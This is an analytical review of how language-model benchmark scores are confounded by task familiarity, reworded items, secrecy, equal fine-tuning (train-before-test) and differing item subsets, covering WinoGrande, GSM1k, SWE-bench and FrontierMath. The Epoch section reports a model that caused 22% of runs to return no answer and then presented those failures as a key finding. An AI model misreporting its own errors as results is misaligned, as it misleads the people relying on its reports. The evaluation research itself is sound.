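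The conclusion depends heavily on WinoGrande, because RoBERTa and ALBERT were well above chance on the original collection. Elazar and colleagues discount those results because, they argue, the collection contains clues. But when they tested for clues by removing the candidates, even a fine-tuned RoBERTa solved only 34% of the non-associative pairs, well below ALBERT's 55% without fine-tuning.

The low WinoGrande scores could also have a simpler cause, which is unfamiliar wording. A model that always prefers the more common of two words gets one sentence right in every pair, so it scores 50% on sentences and 0% on pairs. RoBERTa scored 54.9% on sentences and 12.5% on pairs, so it must have chosen the same word for both sentences in about 85% of pairs. This shows that it was not using the context well, but some of the sentences are hard to make sense of. One WinoGrande training example compares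 a "steel property" with a "wooden property" and says that one "was harder". Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that such unnatural sentences may explain the poor results, and that fine-tuning may partly help models get used to them.

RoBERTa was trained in each format to check whether the new one was harder than the original. It then solved 65.0% of the pairs in the new format and 55.9% in the old. So the new format is easy enough to learn, but it may still be unnatural for a model that hasn't been trained on it.

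Elazar and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on increasing amounts of WinoGrande data. ALBERT improved suddenly at about 500 examples and slowly after about 2,000, while BERT and RoBERTa improved only gradually throughout. Elazar and colleagues argue that a training set cannot cover the enormous number of everyday facts a person knows. A model may learn from the property example that steel is hard, but that will not teach it anything about styrofoam. They would therefore use a training set only to teach the format and keep WinoGrande for testing.

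ALBERT's early jump suggests that pretraining had given it some of the facts and that a few hundred examples taught it to use them, a possibility that Elazar and colleagues don't rule out. The 14-point gap between BERT and RoBERTa after the same WinoGrande training and the success of later models without task training also suggest that some of the knowledge comes from pretraining. Removing the task training is therefore a good way to measure how much a score depends on it, but a low score afterwards doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

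### Rewording the items

If a model has learned a skill, it should handle the same problem in different words. *WinoWhat* tests this with a reworded version of the WinoGrande development set. Researchers at the University of Antwerp had five language models rewrite each sentence so that the blank came at the end. They chose the best version of each sentence and corrected 433 by hand. They removed 82 faulty items and left 22 doubtful ones out of the experiments. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 100 rewritten sentences. All three accepted 85, and at least two accepted 97.

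All ten models in the main experiment did worse on the reworded items, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. The missing items can't account for the whole drop, because even if the model had answered all 104 of them correctly, it would still have scored 76% on the rest.

But the rewording also changed the scoring method. With the original sentences, the researchers put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities of the words that followed. For the trophy sentence, this means comparing the probability of "is too big" after "the trophy" and after "the suitcase". The reworded sentence might end "because of the excessive size of ___", which leaves no words after the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. This method adds up the log probabilities of an option's tokens, so it can favour a short or common word whatever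 the sentence is about.

The researchers consider the new method a better test of whether a model can identify the right noun. But they acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from the effect of the rewording, and that some of their sentences sound unnatural. They plan another version that leaves the blank where it was, which would let them use the original scoring method.

They also looked for leaked items, another possible cause of the drop. The Pile, which the Pythia models were trained on, contained none of the development items in full. Yet the largest Pythia model scored 63% on the original sentences and 52% on the reworded ones. To check the first Llama models, they searched RedPajama, a public collection, and found 22 of the items (1.7%), all from academic papers. The Llama models did not do significantly better on those 22. That is too few items to rule out an effect, but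 1.7% of the items could hardly cause a drop of around ten points. They searched only for exact text, so they would have missed paraphrases.

The most informative comparison uses two further samples of 100 items each. One came from the original Winograd collection, much of which is in public training data. The other came from the WinoGrande test set, whose answers are private, so the researchers worked them out themselves. The table shows the published scores averaged over the ten models.

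| Items | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande development set | 68.7% | 59.4% | 9.3 points |
| WinoGrande test set (100 items) | 67.9% | 58.5% | 9.4 points |
| Winograd collection (100 items) | 81.9% | 58.0% | 23.9 points |

All three sets went through the same change of wording and scoring. Scores on the private and public WinoGrande items fell by almost the same amount, so leaks probably had little to do with that drop. Scores on the Winograd items fell by about 15 points more. Memorised sentences could explain the difference, but so could the rewording, if it removed the accidental clues that Elazar and colleagues found in the Winograd collection.

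### Writing new items to the same recipe

New items avoid the problem of leaked answers, and they worked well in the 2016 Winograd competition. Kocijan and colleagues recall that most entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples. These programs did no better than chance on the new problems.

The best-known modern example is GSM1k, a set of new school maths problems described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned people to write the problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored several points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly memorised the GSM8K problems. But the scores of the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all, and even the models that did worse could still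 solve many problems they had never seen. This supports the view that training for a test can teach a real ability, at least in school maths.

A drop in score on new items is meaningful only if the new items are as hard as the old ones. One way to check is to give both sets to people, or to models trained before the original benchmark appeared. If they also do worse on the new set, it is probably harder.

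A score that doesn't drop on new items has a limited meaning too. If the new items were written by the same method as the old ones, they will share the same format, which the model has already been trained on through thousands of similar problems, and any accidental patterns the method produces. Such items can therefore show that a model has learned the task, but not that it has the broader ability the benchmark is named for.

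Writing enough new items was once the main obstacle. Davis could write about three Winograd schemas an hour, and he kept another 60 unpublished in case they were needed. Language models now write items much faster, and *WinoWhat* cites a 2024 collection by Zahraei and Emami of 3,026 model-written Winograd-style items. People still have to check such items. The reworded sentences, for example, needed 433 corrections.

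### Hidden tests

A benchmark's designers can also keep the test items secret so that developers can't train on them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) asked whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful for longer. They studied 60 benchmarks and tried to measure saturation, the point at which the best models all score about the same, near the highest score any model has reached.

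They compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, or roughly how large a gap could arise by chance. The saturation index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

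To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE as if a test with n items had only √n items. If a test has 10,000 items and the top five models score between 88% and 90%, the calculation uses 100 items, which gives an SE of 4.4 points and an S of 0.81, so the test counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 items, SE is 0.44 points and S is practically zero. They tried both versions and found that the benchmarks ranked in a similar order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

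Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in public and private benchmarks. They take this as evidence against the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a sample this small could easily hide a real difference. If every benchmark had an even chance of being saturated, a group of four would contain one, two or three saturated ones seven times out of eight. The study also measured saturation at only one time and did not track how quickly benchmarks became saturated.

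Secrecy may still have little effect on saturation, because developers who know what kind of question a hidden test contains can train on similar ones. WinoGrande's record score rose rapidly even though its test answers were private. The secrecy makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers, but it did not limit how much developers could train them on similar questions.

Saturation differs from contamination. As Akhtar and colleagues point out, models may all score highly on a good test because they have mastered the task. The saturation index can also be high when the top models are stuck at similarly low scores. Sometimes the items are at fault. For example, OpenAI found that some tests in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified reject working solutions.

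Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in benchmarks with more items, though this partly follows from how the index is defined, because adding items shrinks the standard error. Benchmarks written by experts also seemed to saturate more slowly than crowdsourced ones of similar age. They recommend replacing items regularly and rotating hidden subsets, which would keep questions secret and supply new ones. Developers could still train on similar data, but they would have less time to adapt to any one set.

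### Tasks from real work

All the tests so far keep the benchmark's basic format. A more demanding test is to give models work that someone needs done and judge the results as an employer would. The research group Epoch AI has done this with its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

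In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score each task with a rubric that lists the requirements the group would expect an employee to meet. The score is the percentage of these requirements that the model's work meets. The top two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues consider this a failing score because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

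The requirements the models missed were often the important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A multiple-choice test could not reveal this kind of mistake. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

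Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But on Epoch's own work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's developers may have trained it more heavily for benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues mention as one reason benchmark scores can exaggerate what models can do at work. But the gap could have other causes. Two models can have the same overall index and different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the previous generation, in which GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower in software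 engineering (164 to 167). A model will come out ahead on a set of work tasks that happens to favour its strengths, even if both developers trained for benchmarks equally.

The number of tasks also matters. In a set of 11 equally weighted tasks, a 50-point difference on one task changes the average by 4.5 points. Four such differences would be enough for a 17-point gap.

The same two models rank in the opposite order on another test of professional work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. They chose these fields because they expect the best models to be most valuable there. Epoch's tasks, by contrast, come from a single research organisation. The two results are compatible,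 but they show that "real work", like "commonsense", is not a single thing. An employer can learn more from a small set of its own tasks than from either ranking.

Epoch also changes its set of tasks as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score then leaves out some of the work that models can already do.

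Both work tests compare finished models from different companies, so neither can measure how much a particular round of training contributed. To measure this, a developer needs to run the same model on the same work tasks before and after the training. Zou and colleagues have come closest so far with their AutomationBench comparison, which tested the same model on business tasks before and after training on terminal tasks.

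## Giving every model the same training before comparing them

Someone comparing two companies' models can seldom test each one before and after training, and usually doesn't know how much either company trained its model on tasks like those in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that the evaluator fine-tune every model on the same task data and then compare the scores. They assume that nobody can reliably detect or forbid training on the test task, so they want the evaluator to give every model plenty of it.

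"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares training on benchmark-like data to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude at home were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal way for athletes to prepare.

### A test on 56 base models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and checked that none of the developers' reports mentioned fine-tuning. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report pretraining practices that may amount to training on the test task. Moving the cutoff by two months in either direction did not change the findings.

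A fair comparison also has to allow for the amount of computation in pretraining. The researchers estimated this as six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion tokens, took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion, took 7.2 × 10²³. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, and C is its pretraining computation. r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and practically zero on GSM8K, where the model writes its own answer. An older model's accuracy stays at r until log C reaches cₑ, then rises by α for each further unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same pretraining computation. ε is the remaining random variation.

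Before any fine-tuning, θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on MMLU's auxiliary set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and, separately, on about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, going through the data three times. The older models gained far more, and some that had scored at chance improved by more than ten points. Afterwards θ was close to zero on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant.

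In a more flexible version of the analysis, the newer models' remaining lead on GSM8K was estimated at 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a true lead of up to about six points is still plausible. The MMLU result is firmer because its standard error was only 0.9 points.

The fine-tuning settings could also have favoured the older models. Fine-tuning at first lowered the accuracy of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, and the researchers had to reduce the learning rates for those models. To test whether the settings mattered, they tried five learning rates on each newer model and kept the best, but did not do this for the older models. On MMLU, θ rose only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

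They also recreated the gap deliberately, using only older models and fine-tuning a copy of each on the task data. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals on the task data then removed the lead. The method adds the same amount of training to models that have already had different amounts. It can therefore equalise them only if further training eventually stops making much difference, as it apparently did here.

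### Task practice or memorised items

The newer models might have led on MMLU because they had memorised its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. MMLU's prompts list four lettered options, but prompts for these two benchmarks normally leave the options out, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers.

In this usual format, the newer models had no significant lead at equal computation. When the researchers presented the same items with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Fine-tuning every model on MMLU's auxiliary set removed this lead. Practice at choosing letters would help only with lettered options, so it explains the pattern better than memorising the items, which should have helped in both formats.

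For MMLU, the researchers made the opposite change and compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of the letters. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. The researchers concluded that the newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

A model could have memorised MMLU's questions together with the correct letters, which would help only in the lettered format. Such memorisation is less likely to explain the results on HellaSwag, whose usual format has no letters. Some of the models may still have seen test items, but that isn't needed to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU.

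GSM8K has no lettered options, so the newer models' 19-point lead there needs a different explanation. The 600,000 mathematics examples probably taught the older models some mathematics as well as the expected answer format. If the newer models had already learned the same mathematics, their lead reflected a real difference in ability at release. The experiment shows that the older models could catch up with more training, but not that the newer ones were no better.

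### Effects on rankings and apparent progress

Giving every model the same training changed which ones looked best. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16.

The fine-tuning also changed how whole families of models compared. Before it, every Pythia model scored at about chance, while Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat both Pythia and Llama 2 at similar levels of computation. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Qwen 1.5's pretraining had included instruction data, while Pythia's probably contained little text resembling the tests.

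Models released since November 2023 had raised the best accuracy available at each level of computation, but equal training also cut this improvement to about a sixth of its original size. The newer models kept a practical advantage. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B after similar amounts of pretraining computation, but it has about a ninth of the parameters and takes much less computation to run.

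The task training also affected emergence, the tendency of models to score at chance up to a certain scale and then improve sharply. Older models began to rise above chance on MMLU at about 10²² operations before this training, and at about 6 × 10²⁰ after training on 64,000 task examples. A straight line fitted to accuracy against log C explained 63% of the variation in scores before the training and 95% after it. Developers could therefore predict a large model's score much better from the scores of smaller ones if they first gave all of them the same task training.

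### Benchmarks where a lead remained

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks, without choosing new training data to suit the benchmarks. Before the equal training, the newer models led on all five. The training removed their lead on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MuSR, a reasoning test. On BBH, another reasoning test, the lead shrank by 40% to a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. The lead fell by only 19% on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest problems in MATH, and remained significant on both.

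The people who ran a major leaderboard chose GPQA and MuSR as unlikely to be contaminated, since access to GPQA's items is restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still had an advantage on both, so protecting the test items did not make the models' preparation equal.

The remaining lead on MMLU Pro may come from a poor match between the training data and the test. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the lead after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. But two thirds of it remained, so the newer models may also be better at the harder questions.

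### Comparing rankings across 24 benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues, including two researchers from the 56-model study, named the method train-before-test and tried it on 24 benchmarks. They wanted to know whether models would rank more consistently across benchmarks if every model first received the same training for each one.

They used 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model for five passes through its training set, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation items. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

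They compared rankings using Kendall's τ. For every pair of models, one checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. Without fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way. With train-before-test, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. WinoGrande's average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

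Fine-tuning itself might impose an artificial order on the models. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text well, on documents written after the models' release. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted benchmark rankings after fine-tuning with an average τ of 0.78, which suggests that the rankings reflect differences between the models that existed before fine-tuning. The relationship was weaker for instruction-tuned models, at 0.51.

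After equal training, a single number per model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across the benchmarks, up from 70%. This per-model number is higher for models pretrained with more computation. Benchmarks can easily agree in ranking a 14-billion-parameter model above one with 70 million, so the overall τ may be a poor guide to their agreement on harder comparisons. The table shows agreement within narrower groups.

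| Models compared | τ without fine-tuning | τ with train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Qwen family | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 6 to 7 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text and differ mainly in size, and after equal training, different benchmarks rank them very consistently. The Yi models had similar amounts of pretraining computation, but their rankings still differ from one benchmark to another. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks rank only about 64% of pairs in the same order after equal training, compared with 60% before. Someone choosing the best model of this size still has to test the candidates on their own task.

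The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look better than it is. Of the 37 benchmarks with enough training data, Zhang and colleagues excluded five because fine-tuning failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. They also left out seven of the nine benchmarks that require written answers, which take longer to run and are too hard for the smallest models. The results therefore mainly concern multiple-choice tests on which fine-tuning works.

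### Removing the incentive to train for the test

Equal training might also change what developers do before the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analysed this as a game. Each developer has a model with a fixed underlying ability and can pay for extra task training to raise its score. Its reward depends on its rank. Suppose that nobody has yet done any extra training. The developer in rank r has no reason to start if

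c(eᵣ) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

Here eᵣ is the extra training it needs to overtake the model directly above, c is the cost of that training, and the right-hand side is the additional reward for moving up one place.

Chen and colleagues proved that if even one developer would gain more from overtaking another than the training would cost, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of training choices that leaves every developer content with its own. The developer that gains from overtaking will train to move up, which gives the developer it passes a reason to respond.

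Task training has diminishing returns, so once every model has had plenty of it, a model needs more extra training to overtake another. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on WinoGrande. Without equal training, one model could overtake another with 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, the easiest change in the ranking would take another 384,668 steps, or about 3 million examples, which is 75 passes through WinoGrande's training set.

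The researchers calculated this from fitted curves, so its rough size matters more than the exact figure. They used models from a single family and treated the larger ones as more capable. Their proof assumes that, with equal training, the more capable model always scores higher, and that catching up is no easier for a weaker model at higher scores. These assumptions seem reasonable for a small and a large Qwen model, but they are less certain for two similar models from different companies.

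### Practising on test questions without the answers

Train-before-test requires suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried to avoid the need for such data by using reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions.

The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected form of response. It then attempts each of the benchmark's questions repeatedly without access to the correct answers. The training program treats the model's most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. If six out of ten attempts give 42, for example, the program rewards those six. Wang and Heckel combined the two stages because majority voting can fail if the model can't yet produce sensible answers, and training on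 one example alone tends to make the model overfit to it.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 percentage points. After all the models received the same training, this gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's output, kept its lead.

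Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task, but their evidence has two weaknesses. The scores from before the practice came from other researchers' papers, so differences in test conditions may account for part of the original gap. The base model had also just received reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the same kind of training that had produced some of the models it was compared with, so it may have become better at reasoning as well as more familiar with the task. The results do show that the base model could reach similar scores with only one labelled example.

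Training on test questions ordinarily counts as contamination, even without the answers. Wang and Heckel therefore trained models on half of MATH500, a set of competition problems, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was nearly the same, so the models had learned something that carried over to other questions. Another drawback of majority voting is that it rewards a model for repeating a mistake it usually makes on a question.

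The method may be most useful where labelled data is expensive. Wang and Heckel tried it on clinical cases, where a model must diagnose a patient from their history, examinations and test results. A conventional training set would have required doctors to label more cases. Models that had scored poorly at first reached accuracy comparable to human doctors' after the practice.

### Cost, data and closed models

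Fine-tuning models takes much more computing time than testing them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to fine-tune their models and about 400 to test them. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators could run fewer benchmarks, because rankings from one carry over to others. That argument is good for models of very different sizes but weak for models of similar size, whose rankings still differ between benchmarks.

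Finding training data is often harder than paying for the computation. The AIME competition problems, for example, have no official training set, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that designers of new benchmarks supply one. Even an official set may match the test poorly. Wang and Heckel point out that MMLU's auxiliary set consists largely of reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge. And if a developer has better private training data than the evaluator can obtain, giving every model the same training may not remove the advantage of the developer's model.

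The choice of data can also change the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, changing the single labelled example changed accuracy by less than one point. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because 1,000 examples may be too few for accuracy to level off. Still, an evaluator with several plausible datasets should try more than one before trusting a ranking.

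Many of the models people most want to compare are closed, and some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the companies are at fault and that wider use of train-before-test would encourage them to allow fine-tuning. Until then, an evaluator can put the same worked examples in every model's prompt, which is a weaker form of preparation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, five examples raised the average agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 from fine-tuning.

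Most users also want to know how well a model works as sold. They benefit from any task training the company has done, so a score that removes its effect would mislead them. Comparing models after equal training is more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune the model anyway. The public leaderboard LM-Harmony is meant for such users and ranks models only after fine-tuning them all on the same data.

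### Hardt's position in 2026

Moritz Hardt, who worked on all the train-before-test research except Wang and Heckel's, has become more hopeful about changing developers' behaviour. The 56-model study assumed that nobody could effectively discourage training for the test. In March 2026, Hardt, Chen and Zhang argued that train-before-test could discourage it by making the extra effort not worthwhile. They also called the method imperfect because it may blur the difference between how well a model generalises and how well it adapts during the evaluation.

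Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) is an October interview with Hardt, who has a new book on benchmarks. He considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because they have driven progress despite their flaws. Hardt, Zhang and Dominguez-Olmedo recommend using train-before-test alongside ordinary testing, so that readers can see both how a model performs on release and how well it could perform after further training.

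## How models come to be scored on different items

Equal training makes models' preparation comparable, but a fair comparison also requires them to have answered the same items. Scores reported under the same benchmark's name often come from different items. Sometimes a system's designers pick items that suit it. More often, a few tasks won't run on the evaluator's computers, or the benchmark's owner has corrected some tasks since the last test.

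### Solvers tested on the sentences that suit them

*Towards Addressing the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Sharma, Vo and colleagues, 2015) described a program that looked up commonsense knowledge on the web. To work out who was weak in "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak", the program searched for similar wording and found "She could not lift it because she is a weak girl". There the weak person is the one trying to lift, so the program answered "the man".

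Sharma and colleagues' method works only where one event or trait explains another. Of the 282 sentences then in the Winograd collection, they chose the 71 that required either of two kinds of causal knowledge. Their program answered 53 of these and got 49 right, which is 92% of the sentences it answered, 69% of the chosen subset and 17% of the whole collection. If it guessed randomly on the other 229 sentences, we would expect it to get about 58% of the collection right.

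Sharma and colleagues were open about using a subset, and 69% is a fair summary of how their method does on the sentences it was meant for. Quoting it next to a score on the whole collection is misleading. Kocijan and colleagues report that when Zhang and Song tested the same program on a different subset in 2018, it did no better than chance. Zhang and Song's own system has a published score of 60.3%, also on a modified collection. Solvers based on rules and logic used so many different subsets that Kocijan and colleagues did not put the results in a table.

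Neural networks of the period were also scored on different items. Two systems from 2017 were trained on pairs of causes and effects, but one scored 70% on a modified set and the other scored 52.8% on WSC273. The systems differed in other ways too, so nobody can say how much of the 17-point gap comes from the choice of sentences.

### Versions of the Winograd test

Even researchers who use a whole collection can choose between versions of it. The set of Winograd schemas on Davis's web page grew over the years, and the standard file now has 285 sentences (WSC285). Many researchers still use only the first 273 (WSC273) to compare their results with earlier ones. The choice makes little difference. A model that gets 246 of the 273 right scores 90.1%, and its score on all 285 must be between 86.3% and 90.5%.

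PDP, the set of pronoun problems, differs more. Morgenstern and colleagues took its 122 problems from books, newspapers and magazines because writing Winograd schemas was slow. In one, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel "while she dressed the little baby", and the question is who "she" is. The problems have no twin sentences, so a sentence's structure may reveal the answer. Some have more than two candidate answers, which lowers the guessing score to about 45%.

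*A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018) reports scores of 70.0% on 60 Pronoun Disambiguation Problems (PDP) and 63.7% on WSC273 for the same method. The choice of test also affected which techniques seemed useful. Adding supervised training and a hand-built knowledge base to an older system raised its score by 19 points on PDP but only 3 on WSC273.

The ranking of two systems can even reverse from one set of items to another. The table gives the scores Kocijan and colleagues list for a BERT-based system by Pengcheng He and colleagues and for the RoBERTa model that Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned on WinoGrande.

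| System | WSC273 | WNLI | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-based system (2019) | 75.1% | 89% | 90.0% |
| RoBERTa with WinoGrande (2019) | 90.1% | 85.6% | 87.5% |

RoBERTa is far ahead on WSC273 and slightly behind on WNLI and PDP. It trails by only five items on WNLI, so the two systems may be about equal there. Someone who saw only the WNLI and PDP scores could not tell how large the gap on WSC273 is.

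The PDP scores may not be comparable with each other either. RoBERTa's 87.5% is 70 correct answers out of 80. Another system in the same list scored 86.7%, which is 52 out of 60 and isn't possible with 80 items. Researchers evidently used at least two selections of PDP problems under the same name.

Human scores vary in the same way. Kocijan and colleagues list human accuracy of 92.1% on 143 schemas from WSC273 and 86.5% on the full set, from studies with different participants. A developer who wants to report "human-level" accuracy can compare a model with the lower figure.

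### The 37 associative sentences

Leaving out items matters because items are rarely equally hard. For example, *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) used human annotators to identify 37 associative sentences in WSC273. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs but seldom about repairing trees, so word association favors the roof. Elazar and colleagues later obtained largely the same list with an automatic measure.

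Trichelair and colleagues then scored several systems separately on these sentences and on the remaining 236. The ensemble in the table combines the predictions of ten language models. The Knowledge Hunter is a rule-based program that gathers evidence from search engines. It is scored as if it guesses when it finds no evidence.

| System | All 273 sentences | 37 associative | Other 236 |
|---|---|---|---|
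| GPT-2 (774 million parameters) | 69.2% | 91.9% | 65.7% |
| Ensemble of ten language models | 61.5% | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| Knowledge Hunter | 57.1% | 50.0% | 58.3% |

The ensemble gets about 12 more sentences right than the Knowledge Hunter on the full collection. Without the 37 associative sentences, which break the rules of the test, it gets three or four fewer right. That difference is too small to show that the Knowledge Hunter is better, but the ensemble's whole advantage came from those 37 sentences.

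A subset's score therefore depends on how many easy items it contains. If a researcher tested GPT-2 on 100 sentences that included all 37 associative ones, we would expect a score of about 75%, compared with about 66% if the 100 sentences included none of them.

### Tasks that would not run

Developers of current models rarely choose items as freely as the early Winograd researchers did, but they still leave some out. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. In each task, the model receives a program and a bug report from a real open-source project and tries to fix the bug by changing the program. A set of tests then checks whether the bug is fixed.

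OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives a score of 74.9% and states that it omits 23 of the 500 tasks. In one note on the page, OpenAI explains that the solutions to these tasks "did not reliably pass" on its computers, and in another it says that the tasks could not run there. OpenAI lists all 23 tasks, of which seven come from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, and only two from Django, a framework for websites, so the omissions are not a random sample.

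GPT-5 solved about 357 of the remaining 477 tasks. Its score on the full benchmark would be about 71% if it failed all 23 omitted tasks and about 76% if it solved them all. The comparison with o3, OpenAI's earlier model, is safer because the same footnote applies to both models' scores.

Other evaluators have used different subsets. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 tasks, then fixed the problems that had excluded the other 11 and used all 500 for later models. Epoch itself uses 484. Some of the 16 tasks it leaves out have tests that need internet access, and others specify incompatible software versions.

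Epoch AI also estimated how much its omissions change a score. GPT-5 Mini scores 59.9% on the public ranking with every task included and would score 59.8% without the 16. The effect could in theory reach 3.2 points, for a model that solved every other task and none of the 16. That is unlikely, since models in the public ranking have solved 11 of the 16 at least once. OpenAI's list is longer, but the effect of leaving out a few tasks like these is probably well under the theoretical limit there too, though it could still change the order of two models one point apart.

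### FrontierMath and the o3 dispute

A larger disagreement arose over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, Epoch published its own result of closer to 10% in April 2025.

OpenAI and Epoch AI tested o3 on different sets of FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, while Epoch used 290 from a later version. OpenAI may also have given o3 more computing time or better tools. The model OpenAI tested was a pre-release version that differed from the released one.

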